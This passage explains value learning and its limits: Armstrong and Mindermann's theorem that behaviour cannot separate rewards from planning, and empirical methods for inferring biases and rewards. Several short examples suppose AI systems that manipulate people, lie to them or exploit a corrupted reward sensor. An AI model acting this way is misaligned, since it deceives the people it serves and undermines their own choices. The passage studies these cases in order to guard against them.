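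The short-sighted walker answers these offers the same way, because everything is one step away. Suppose the learner varies the distance to the meal instead. As before, the walker's choices would imply that the snack's reward is between 0.81 and 0.9 of the meal's if he were optimal. The two experiments give contradictory results, so the learner can infer that he isn't optimal under any fixed rewards for the two foods.

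But it doesn't show which experiment to believe. He may value the snack at 0.4 of a meal and be unable to see far ahead. Or he may value it at 0.85 and plan well, but recklessly give up a good snack for a poor chance at a meal. Both accounts fit all of these choices, but they differ on what is best for him when the meal is three steps away.

A further experiment could rule out either account, but others would always fit the behaviour. The proof for a single environment extends to many environments if the planner takes the environment as an input along with the reward. For any reward, some such planner returns exactly what the demonstrator does in each environment. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by assuming that the demonstrator is optimal in every environment, which fixes the planner in advance.

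### Half of the worst possible loss

A learner that knows nothing about the planner can't put a useful limit on its losses either. This result comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds it gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, where water has short-circuited its sensor. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether standing in the shower is good and baking cakes is bad, or the reverse.

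Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to a learner that sees behaviour instead of a corrupted signal. Let $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)$ be the regret of a policy π that the learner itself might follow, if the demonstrator's true reward is $R$. Then for every π,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\geq\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Every policy is worth exactly as much under $-R$ as it is under $R$, with the sign reversed, so the best policy for $-R$ is the worst one for $R$. Adding the regrets of π under both rewards gives

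$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R)=\left(\max_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}-V_R^{\pi}\right)+\left(V_R^{\pi}-\min_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}\right)=\max_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}-\min_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}$$

The value of π cancels out, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half the gap in value between the best and worst policies. Choosing the reward with the widest gap completes the proof. Everitt and colleagues used rewards between 0 and 1, so they paired $R$ with $1-R$, but the argument is the same.

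Suppose a robot chooses a path on the walker's behalf, and each food may be worth anything from −10 to 10. If the robot takes the near path, it loses 16.29 in the worst case, where the snack is worth −10 and the meal 10. If it takes the far path, it can lose just as much, with the two rewards swapped. If it tosses a coin, it loses at most 8.145 on average, half as much. A robot that knows nothing about the planner and is judged only by its worst case can do no better than toss a coin, even after watching the walker for years.

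This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often a learner would do that badly. The introduction to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper describes the potential regret as near-maximal, but they later state only half the maximum. Everitt and colleagues don't find their own result surprising, because allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. Allowing every possible planner likewise removes the connection between what people do and what they want. The theorem would matter much less if some mild assumption restored that connection.

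### Three short explanations and a reversed one

The usual mild assumption is Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, which gets around most results of this type. It seems promising for the walker too, since "he likes snacks" sounds simpler than "he hates snacks and always does the opposite of what he wants".

Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a given programming language. They then construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, that are compatible with any policy π.

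| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\,0)$ | Returns π whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| $(p_g,\,R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |
| $(-p_g,\,-R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |

A minus sign in front of a planner means that it treats every reward as its negative, so $-p(R)=p(-R)$. The greedy planner $p_g$ follows π because only π's action earns a reward. In the bottom row the two minus signs cancel, which gives the same policy. For the walker, none of these pairs involves the value of food. They describe a man who wants nothing and goes to the snack by rote, a man who wants only to do exactly what he does, and a man who hates everything he does but does it anyway.

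All three are short to describe once one has the policy, and every compatible pair provides the policy. Take the simplest compatible pair, run its planner on its reward, and the output is π. A few more instructions turn π into a planner that ignores its input, or into the reward $R_\pi$. Finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop that remembers the best one so far, and negation takes a minus sign. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if these constructions never lengthen the shortest program by more than $c$. In such a language $L$,

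$$K_L(p_\pi,0)\;\leq\;\min_{(p,R):\,p(R)=\pi}K_L(p,R)+c$$

where $K_L$ is the complexity, and the same bound holds for the other two degenerate pairs. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and $c$ is 100. Then no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,100.

Their other proposition concerns the pair we want the learner to find, $(\dot p,\dot R)$, a description of the person's desires and biases that people would accept as reasonable. Its negation $(-\dot p,-\dot R)$ produces the same policy, and its complexity is within $c$ of the original. The negated pair describes someone who wants the opposite of everything the person wants, and who is as consistently bad at getting it as the person is good at getting what they want. The degenerate pairs look suspicious because one half of each is trivial, but both halves of the negated pair are as detailed as those of the true pair.

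How reassuring the constant $c$ is depends on the prior. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. The propositions therefore do not rule out that a simplicity prior would favour the reasonable pair over the degenerate ones, if the reasonable pair were the shortest. A simplicity prior is less likely to help against the negated pair. A program that finds the smallest number in a list is as long as one that finds the largest, so any difference in length between the reasonable pair and the negated pair would probably come from how the language writes signs.

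Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the difficulty. The pair $(p_\pi,0)$ takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair looks slower, because checking every action against $R_\pi$ means running the policy once per action, or twice at the fork. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid these repeated runs by letting the planner read the program that computes the reward. If that program has the form "1 if this is what π does", the planner runs π once and returns the action π chooses.

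Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple also doesn't help, because the zero reward is as simple as a reward can be and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. A rule could instead require the two to be equally complex, but a pair could satisfy it by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest, which allows the complexity to be divided in any required proportion.

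In practice, learners use regularisation, such as the penalty on large weights in margin methods, rather than searching through all programs for the shortest. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents the argument informally. In an introduction to it, Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every form of regularisation, though he thinks it suggests that regularisation would fail as well.

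### The part that remains a conjecture

The argument that a simplicity prior picks the wrong pair also requires the reasonable pair to be markedly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. They can't prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and having one would already come close to solving the problem. They support it with three arguments of unequal strength.

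They first argue that human irrationality takes a great deal of information to describe. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of this bias, which psychologists call anchoring, and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In general, the pair determines how much the person is losing in every state they could be in. This loss is trivial to describe for the degenerate pairs, since it is zero everywhere for two of them and 1 at every step for the anti-greedy one.

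This shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but so is the policy, which specifies what a person would do in every possible situation. The size of each bias may already follow from the policy in a fairly simple way. The conjecture holds only if the reasonable pair contains a lot of information that the policy lacks.

They also give more direct evidence, from disagreement between people. American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about which answer is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also change what people report about their own values. A particular division into planner and reward would therefore reflect the culture, personality and recent history of whoever made it, none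 of which is in the demonstrator's policy.

But this shows only that many ways of dividing behaviour into rationality and reward are reasonable to somebody. If there are a million of them, specifying a typical one takes about 20 bits beyond the policy, but the one with the shortest description could take far fewer. If any reasonable division would do, the learner needs only that one.

They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences and haven't found one. This is weak evidence, because a short program can be very hard to find from its output. They partly concede this by calling the evidence indicative rather than a proof. Somebody who saw a million digits of π without knowing their source might never guess that a few lines of code produce them.

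The conjecture could also be false if the shortest program for a person's policy contained a recognisable planner applied to a recognisable reward. This is possible because people's actions come from brains that do, in some sense, represent goals and work out how to reach them. The reasonable pair would then be about as short as any compatible pair could be, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to include it. But a compressed description of a brain seems more likely to have many interacting parts, with no obvious line between what the person wants and how they pursue it. Drawing that line would require a judgement that simplicity doesn't supply. The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproven, and the negated pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true.

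Critics have objected that the argument would prove too much, because physics also has degenerate explanations. A single law that lists everything that ever happens could replace both the simple laws and the initial conditions. By the same reasoning, this law is only a constant more complex than the simplest theory, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

The analogy holds mathematically, but the two problems differ in what the division is for. A physicist who only wants to predict events can divide the theory in any way that gives the right predictions. The learner can already predict what a person will do, since it has the whole policy from the start. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes this point by comparison with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it.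 One attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy them, and the four explanations of the snack have quite different consequences for how to do that.

### Choosing the language, and looking inside

Complexity depends on the programming language. An object's complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. One could therefore design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and note that defining a reasonable language is an open problem. But simplicity still couldn't identify the reasonable pair, because whoever designed such a language would have to know the pair already and would be putting the assumption about the person into the language instead of the prior.

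Another possible way out is to observe more than behaviour. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, judge from his manner that he has the four tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

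If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might be able to tell whether she wants to win or lose. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Armstrong and Mindermann use this example to show that an algorithm's internals can contain information about preferences that its actions don't. The theorem covers only the policy, so it doesn't rule out progress of this kind. But the observer must know that the part of the program labelled as Bob's behaviour really represents it, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled.

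Sometimes even knowing an agent's full algorithm isn't enough to separate its rationality from its reward. Armstrong describes an agent programmed only to press one button repeatedly until an outsider presses a button marked X, after which it presses a different one. One can regard X as overriding the agent's wishes, freeing the agent to follow them, or changing what it enjoys.

### How people manage it

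People constantly attribute preferences and mistakes to one another, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people can only do this because they share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which desires are likely. *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* likewise says that observing humans is not enough to derive the human ability to understand other minds.

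The reply also explains why the problem is easy to overlook. Everyone understands the short sentence "He wanted the meal but he was impatient" because listeners supply most of its meaning. This makes the division between wanting and impatience seem simple. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with social skills, which feel effortless but are very hard to write as a program.

The theorem also applies when a learner asks people what they want. What a person says is part of their policy, so "I wish I'd had the meal" is evidence about the reward only if the learner assumes that the speaker is sincere and knows what they want. That assumption is usually sensible, but a different planner could produce the same sentence from a different reward.

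Agreement between people shows that they share assumptions, but those assumptions could still be wrong. Shared assumptions may be nearly as good as true ones for building a system that people are content with. *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* grants that what other people want is usually obvious, which can make the theorem look highly theoretical, but argues that it matters in practice. One practical effect, listed among the restatements in *other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, is that programmers who correct an error in a system that learns values are often putting their own preferences into it. If a learner concluded that the short-sighted walker dislikes meals, a programmer would call it a bug, but the conclusion fits the walker's behaviour perfectly.

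### Favouring capable demonstrators

Several people have proposed replacing simplicity with a more specific assumption. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader suggests requiring that the reward be simple and that the planner be effective, meaning that the person does much better by their own reward than they would by acting at random. This rules out the explanations in which the person wants nothing or always does the worst thing. Another reader argues that a single everyday choice is enough to reject them, because someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich was probably not trying to stab himself and failing.

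Armstrong answers that ruling out any particular reward is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but so many wrong rewards are simpler than the right one that excluding them all with examples would amount to specifying the right reward by hand. The reader replies that each test excludes a large class of bad rewards and that the proportion of bad ones must fall. They don't settle the question, and it can't be settled in general because the answer depends on which tests one chooses and which rewards those tests fail to exclude.

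Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a formal version of the capability assumption as part of a protocol for identifying an AI system's user and inferring what that user wants. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) presents it, under the name Physicalist Superimitation, as a hypothesised design. Adapted to the notation used here, it gives a reward the probability

$$P(R)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(R)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\left[V_R^{\pi'}\geq V_R^{\dot\pi}\right]}$$

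where π′ is a policy drawn at random. The numerator favours simple rewards. The denominator is the chance that random behaviour would do at least as well as the demonstrator, so a reward scores highly if the demonstrator is unusually good at obtaining it. Under a zero reward every policy does equally well, the chance is 1, and the reward gains nothing from the denominator.

If all random policies are equally likely, the reward $R_\pi$ for doing exactly what the person does is strongly favoured, because almost no random policy would earn as much. With a million choices between two actions, the chance of a random policy doing so is one in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which outweighs the complexity of $R_\pi$ if the person can be described in fewer than a million bits. Drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior reduces this advantage, because the person's own policy then comes up more often.

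The formula rules out the absurd explanations, but it can still favour the wrong reward when a person errs systematically. At the four forks described earlier, the short-sighted walker took the meal twice and the snack twice, which is one of 16 possible policies. Under his true rewards of 4 and 10, six of the 16 have a total value at least as high as his. If the snack were worth 8.5, only three would. If the 16 policies are equally likely and the two rewards equally simple, the formula therefore gives the wrong reward twice as much weight as the true one. The walker is less competent than he could be, but the formula gives more weight to rewards that make him look competent.

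A reply in the same discussion on Armstrong's post raises a more serious version of this worry. Suppose that, for reasons nobody understands, human actions make some terrible future more likely than random actions would. A system that assumes people are good at getting what they want would conclude that they want that future. Assuming competence is much weaker than assuming optimality, and it probably holds for most everyday choices. But it is still an assumption about the planner, and it is least reliable in the situations where people most need help.

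### What it means for a margin loss

A good fit can't confirm a margin method's assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. If the reward may depend freely on states and actions, $R_\pi$ satisfies every margin constraint for any deterministic policy. Following π earns 1 at each step, and departing from it once loses exactly that 1, so for every other action $a$

$$Q^{*}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{*}(s,a)=1$$

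A learner with a margin of 1 would therefore reach zero loss for a chess master, a beginner, and someone who rolled dice to choose a move for each position and then always played that move. In a short talk on the theorem, Armstrong gives "humans are fully rational" as one of the simplest explanations of human behaviour, and in this setting no behaviour can contradict it.

When the reward is restricted to a few features, the data can conflict with the assumption of optimality, as the short-sighted walker's choices at the four forks do. Such a conflict means that something is wrong, but the fault could lie in the planner or in the list of features. Slack allows the learner to fit a reward without identifying which is at fault.

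Even a perfect fit under restricted features doesn't determine the sign of the reward weights. A margin learner infers weights of about 0.67 for the snack and −0.54 for the meal from the walker who always takes the snack. A learner that assumed he always chooses the worst available option would infer −0.67 and 0.54. Both sets of weights have the same length, need no slack and predict a snack every evening, so testing on new evenings can't distinguish them. The Boltzmann model has the same symmetry, because reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves the probabilities at the fork unchanged. Researchers assume β is positive because they believe people generally try to get what they want, which is reasonable but not learned from the demonstrations.

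The choice of planner also affects whether a system can recognise manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. If the system assumes a planner that is always fully rational, it treats whatever people do after the manipulation as what they now want. If it assumes a planner that stops being rational once someone interferes with it, the original reward still applies, and the purchases count as losses. A robot that persuaded the walker that the far path was flooded would see him take the snack every evening. If it assumed that he was optimal and knew the paths, it would infer that he preferred the snack.

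## Assumptions and data that make the separation possible

A walker who takes the snack every evening may either prefer snacks or be unable to see as far ahead as the meal. To tell which, a learner needs another kind of data or an assumption about how he chooses. One such assumption is a bound on his losses, but this leaves a wide range of rewards possible. Other methods try to narrow the range further by starting from tasks whose rewards are already known, allowing only a few kinds of mistake, looking for events that change the future but not the present, or stating explicitly what counts as rational.

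### Tasks with known rewards

Two accounts fit all the walker's earlier choices. In one, he values the snack at 0.4 of a meal but can't see far ahead. In the other, he values it at 0.85 and plans well but gambles recklessly. Suppose a researcher replaces the food with coins, 4 on the near path and 10 on the far one, and assumes that the walker wants as many coins as possible. If he is short-sighted, he would take the 4, and if he is reckless, he would go on to the 10.

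If he takes the 4, the learner can infer that he overlooks anything three steps away. It can then ignore his choice at the fork where the meal is three steps away and use his choices between gambles one step away, which imply that he values the snack at between a quarter and half of a meal. This works only if he plans the same way for food as for coins.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from such tasks. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. Their network $f_\theta$ takes a map $w$ and a reward $r$ and returns a policy, and learning has two steps:

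$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell\left(f_\theta(w_i,r_i),\,\pi_i\right), \qquad \hat r=\arg\min_{r}\;\ell\left(f_{\hat\theta}(w,r),\,\pi\right)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the network predicts the demonstrator's policy. In the first step, the rewards $r_i$ are known, and training adjusts the network. In the second step, the network stays fixed, and training adjusts the reward until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's.

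A second version doesn't require known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The demonstrators were programs moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive, one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Six more were versions of these with Boltzmann noise added. The learner saw 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 came with rewards, and the learner had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate a fixed optimal or Boltzmann-rational planner.

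They scored each inferred reward by the true reward an optimal planner would collect by following it, as a percentage of the maximum. The middle columns below show the mean score over the six demonstrators of each kind.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, optimality assumed | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, Boltzmann model assumed | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
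| Learned planner, known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, started near optimality | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, near-optimality assumed | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both learned planners did better overall than either fixed assumption. But when the demonstrators had systematic biases and no noise, learning the planner was hardly better than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square, which is the only information the learner needs in these grids. The clearest gain came with noisy hyperbolic discounters, on which the version with known rewards scored about 99 and the network that assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator scored 74 to 77.

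The network itself introduced error. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the possible reward, while the learned planners recovered 87 to 89 per cent. Without noise, the exact planner also did better than the learned ones on every biased demonstrator, even though its model of them was wrong. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias was much smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner.

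The assumption of near-optimality was also essential. When the network started from random settings and learned the planner and rewards together, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do when the walls moved. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimality and 26 per cent for the exact planner, which inferred the best rewards. Accuracy is a rough measure because several actions are often equally good. Still, a designer who chose the method that best predicted behaviour would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were nearly useless. A better check is to hold back some tasks with known rewards and see whether the method recovers those rewards.

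### Learning the reward directly

Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner altogether. They train a network on many tasks for which they have both behaviour and rewards, and it learns to go straight from one to the other. One part of the network, $f$, condenses the demonstrations $T_1,\dots,T_N$ into a summary of the task. A second part, $g$, uses the summary to predict the reward in any state $S$. Training minimises the squared error

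$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(g\left(S,\,f(T_1,\dots,T_N)\right)-R(S)\right)^2\right]$$

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network trained to a perfect fit, the prediction approaches the average reward of everyone in the training data who behaves the same way. Acting on this average gives the highest expected return, because the value of a policy is linear in the reward. The proof assumes that behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training.

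This guarantee is about averages and doesn't identify each person's reward. Suppose the training data include many walkers who always take the snack. Some are snack-lovers, whose rewards are 10 for the snack and 4 for the meal. The rest are short-sighted, and their rewards are 4 for the snack and 10 for the meal. If half are short-sighted, the network gives both foods a reward of 7, and a robot using it brings everyone the snack. If four fifths are short-sighted, it gives the snack 5.2 and the meal 8.8, and the robot brings everyone the meal. The robot switches to the meal when about 62 per cent of these walkers are short-sighted. The mix of people in the training data thus acts as a prior over planners.

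The main experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. After the learner had trained on 1,280 tasks, a new policy trained on the rewards it inferred closed 82 per cent of the distance between the object and its goal, compared with 90 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

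The learner also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place. An arm that always aims at the mirror image of its target reveals the target as precisely as one that aims straight at it, if the learner has enough examples to infer the rule. Random errors were more harmful because they destroy information.

The method needs a lot of labelled data. In one test, the demonstrator circled a wrong position. With 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled states in each, the learner scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.78 on picking and placing. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the scores fell to 0.50 and 0.02. When the labelled states did not cover every state the policy might reach, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy exploited.

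On the grids from 2019, Schwarzer and colleagues report scores close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. In every case, these scores match or exceed those of the learned planner with known rewards. They think the improvement comes from not having to learn a planner and then invert it. If so, the earlier method's losses came mostly from its network, not from a lack of information in the demonstrations.

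### A narrow family of mistakes

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices reveal only the product of β and the reward. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, separate the two by assuming that the size of the reward is known. They study two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, payoffs are weighted sums of known features, and each player responds to the other with Boltzmann noise. The frequencies of play then satisfy

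$$\beta X\theta = y$$

where $\theta$ holds the unknown weights, $X$ the differences in features between actions, and $y$ the logarithms of the ratios between choice frequencies. Solving the equations gives $\beta\theta$. If the length of $\theta$ is known, dividing the length of the solution by it gives β. Virk and colleagues prove that, with this length known, the answer is unique if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights and the players don't choose uniformly at random.

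The same method works for a walker with a β of 0.376 (0.38 when rounded). One fork gives a single equation, which isn't enough for two rewards. Suppose the walker also chooses between the meal and an empty clearing, and takes the meal 94 per cent of the time. Then

$$\beta(0.729m-0.9s)=1.39 \quad\text{and}\quad \beta(0.729m)=2.74$$

so βs is 1.50 and βm is 3.76. Their ratio is 0.4, as it should be. The vector (1.50, 3.76) has length 4.05, and the true rewards (4, 10) have length 10.77, so β is 4.05/10.77, or 0.376. A learner that knew only that the snack was worth 4 could get the same answer from 1.50/4.

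If the assumed length of the weights is wrong, the estimated β is wrong in inverse proportion, but the ratio between the foods stays right. Virk and colleagues found this in simulations too. They also compared their method with one that takes β as given, using a true β of 0.5 and weights of length 1. The average error was 0.12 for their method and 0.14 for the other method with the correct β, but the other method's error rose to 0.50 when it assumed a β of 1 and to 1.04 when it assumed 0.25. Assuming double the true β halves the length of the weights, and assuming half of it doubles them, which would alone produce errors of 0.5 and 1. The wrong β therefore had little effect on the direction of the weights. Virk and colleagues take the larger errors as evidence that estimating β is necessary, but a planner needs only the direction to choose the best action.

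Additional choices can show that the Boltzmann model is wrong. The daydreamer chooses wrongly on two evenings in ten, whatever the stakes. From the two forks, the learner infers that he is indifferent to snacks, so it predicts that he will choose the snack and the clearing equally often. But he takes the snack on 80 per cent of evenings.

The same test does not detect short-sightedness. A noisy walker who can't see the meal chooses the meal and the clearing equally often, and takes the snack over either on 80 per cent of evenings. A Boltzmann model in which the meal is worth nothing fits all three forks perfectly. The learner would discover that this value is wrong only if somebody moved the meal to within two steps of the fork.

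Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow systematic errors by comparing several people who do the same task. Each demonstrator $i$ has a precision $\beta_i$ and sees a distorted version of the shared reward, with weights $\theta+b_i$:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\beta_i\,Q^{\text{soft}}_{\theta+b_i}(s,a)\right)$$

The learner looks for the shared weights $\theta$, the biases and the precisions that make the recorded behaviour most probable. The true weights are among many that fit equally well, because subtracting any vector from $\theta$ and adding it to every bias $b_i$ leaves each person's behaviour the same. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they therefore can't guarantee recovering the true reward.

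The neural-network version adds a penalty on the size of the biases. If each person's perceived reward is well determined and the penalty is light, the total squared bias is smallest when the shared reward is the average of the perceived rewards. The method then assumes, in effect, that people's biases cancel out. Suppose two of five walkers perceive the meal's true lead of 3.69, and the other three are short-sighted and act as if the snack led by 3.6. The meal's average lead is −0.68, so the learner infers that everyone really prefers the snack. If only two of the five were short-sighted, the meal's average lead would be 0.77.

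The simulated tests suited this assumption. In a grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the demonstrators' biases from a distribution centred on zero. Their method's policies did 30 per cent better on average than those from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. In Lunar Lander, with the noisiest and most biased demonstrators, their method earned 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return. The same algorithm without the added terms earned 0.68 times that return.

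They also combined recordings of people playing two Atari games with play by a trained program. Their method scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for the algorithm without the added terms. The human recordings came from web browsers and differed from the program's in colour and timing, so the gain may come from handling mismatched data as much as from correcting human error. Outside the grid world, they measured only the policies' performance and did not check the rewards.

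### An event that changes only the future

Economists who study repeated choices, such as decisions about housing, have a similar problem with discounting. Someone who gives up little now for the future may discount it steeply or may not want what it offers. The 2021 survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes one solution, an exclusion restriction, as a variable that affects expected future payoffs but not current ones. The analyst assumes that such a variable exists, then uses people's responses to it to measure how much they care about the future.

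Suppose a sign at the fork shows whether the kitchen is serving a large meal or a small one. The walker can eat the snack there or walk one step to the kitchen, where he can eat the meal or go home, which has value zero. He chooses with Boltzmann noise, and all values are scaled so that β = 1.

We can infer the value of each meal from his choices in the kitchen. Suppose he eats the large meal on 95 per cent of visits and the small one on half of them. Under the Boltzmann model, the meals are then worth $\ln 19$ and $\ln 1$, and a choice between a meal worth $v$ and nothing is worth $\ln(1+e^v)$. That choice is worth $\ln 20$ for the large meal and $\ln 2$ for the small one, so the sign changes the value of reaching the kitchen by $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

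At the fork, he walks on 80 per cent of the time when the sign promises a large meal and 50 per cent of the time when it promises a small one. The odds of walking on change from 1 to 4, so

$$\gamma\,\ln 10=\ln 4, \qquad \gamma\approx 0.60$$

The value of the snack and the effort of the walk don't appear in this equation because the sign doesn't change either of them. Once γ is known, either set of choices shows that eating the snack is worth 0.42 more than taking the step, ignoring later rewards. A learner that assumed a γ of 0.9 would calculate this difference as 1.31 from the evenings with a large meal and 0.62 from the others. The contradiction would show that something in the model was wrong.

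The result holds only if the sign has no immediate effect. Suppose the smell of the larger meal also makes the walk more pleasant by $\ln 2$. Then only half of the response comes from looking ahead, and the true discount factor is 0.30.

Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that each such restriction gives one equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation can have several solutions, but only finitely many. Suppose a sign indicates that walking on will bring a reward 3 higher on the next step and 3 lower on the step after, with no choices in between. If the log-odds of walking on rise by 0.63, the equation is $3\gamma-3\gamma^2=0.63$, which holds for both 0.3 and 0.7. A second sign that changed only the next step's reward would show which value is correct.

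The restriction is also testable. Abbring and Daljord prove that it rules out some patterns of choice that the unrestricted model allows. If the sign for a large meal had increased how often the walker went on, from 50 to 95 per cent of evenings, γ would have to be 1.28. Anyone who discounts the future has a γ below 1, so this result would mean that either the sign affects the present or the model of choice is wrong.

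A person with a present bias discounts all future rewards by an extra factor κ, so a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\kappa\gamma^t$. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that a choice one period before the end reveals only the product κγ. The walker's 0.60 could therefore come from a γ of 0.60 and no present bias, or from a γ of 0.9 and a κ of 0.67. To separate them, the analyst needs a second restriction on an earlier choice. With no decisions in between, a sign about the step after next would have weight 0.36 in the first case and 0.54 in the second.

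### Stating what counts as rational

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions, together with enough data, would determine the rest. They describe a promising first attempt, which is to start a flexible planner at noisy rationality and let it adapt. Shah and colleagues' second version does the same but starts with an optimal planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose looking inside the person's algorithm, as in their example of Alice and Bob at poker. An observer who could read the walker's planning program might see that it stops after two steps and so never compares the meal's value. The observer would still have to assume that the quantity the program compares represents what the walker wants. In the poker game, watching Alice when she knows Bob's hand would also help, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret such evidence already rely on many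 normative assumptions.

Another idea treats biases as sensible ways to save effort. Suppose the effort of looking a third step ahead reduces the walker's reward by 0.5, and a meal is there only one evening in ten. Looking would gain him 3.69 on those evenings, or 0.37 on average, so he does better not to look. This is a reason to build an expectation of short-sightedness into the learner before it has data on his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann think that such reasoning could supply a prior over planners in theory but would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that explaining biases through the conditions in which humans evolved assumes that people's goals are roughly what evolution selected for, an assumption they reject.

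A normative assumption can also specify which behaviour should not count as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's reward when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour has high regret under that reward. The robot that lies to the walker about a flood meets this definition, because the lie reduces his reward by 3.69. But a robot that could cure his short-sightedness and doesn't also meets it. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the definition has no natural default and doesn't capture a person's right to decide for themselves.

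Treating manipulated wants as ones that probably don't count also isn't enough to stop a system from manipulating people. Suppose a robot could make a walker who already goes to the meal crave the pebbles along the far path. He would still eat the meal, worth 7.29. If the robot assigns a 1 per cent probability to the craving being what he truly wants, in which case satisfying it would be worth 20, the expected value of manipulating him is $0.01\times 20+0.99\times 7.29$, or 7.42, which is more than the expected value of leaving him alone.

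Behaviour can't show that a normative assumption is false, although it can show that the assumption has consequences people reject.

### Whether a bias carries over to another task

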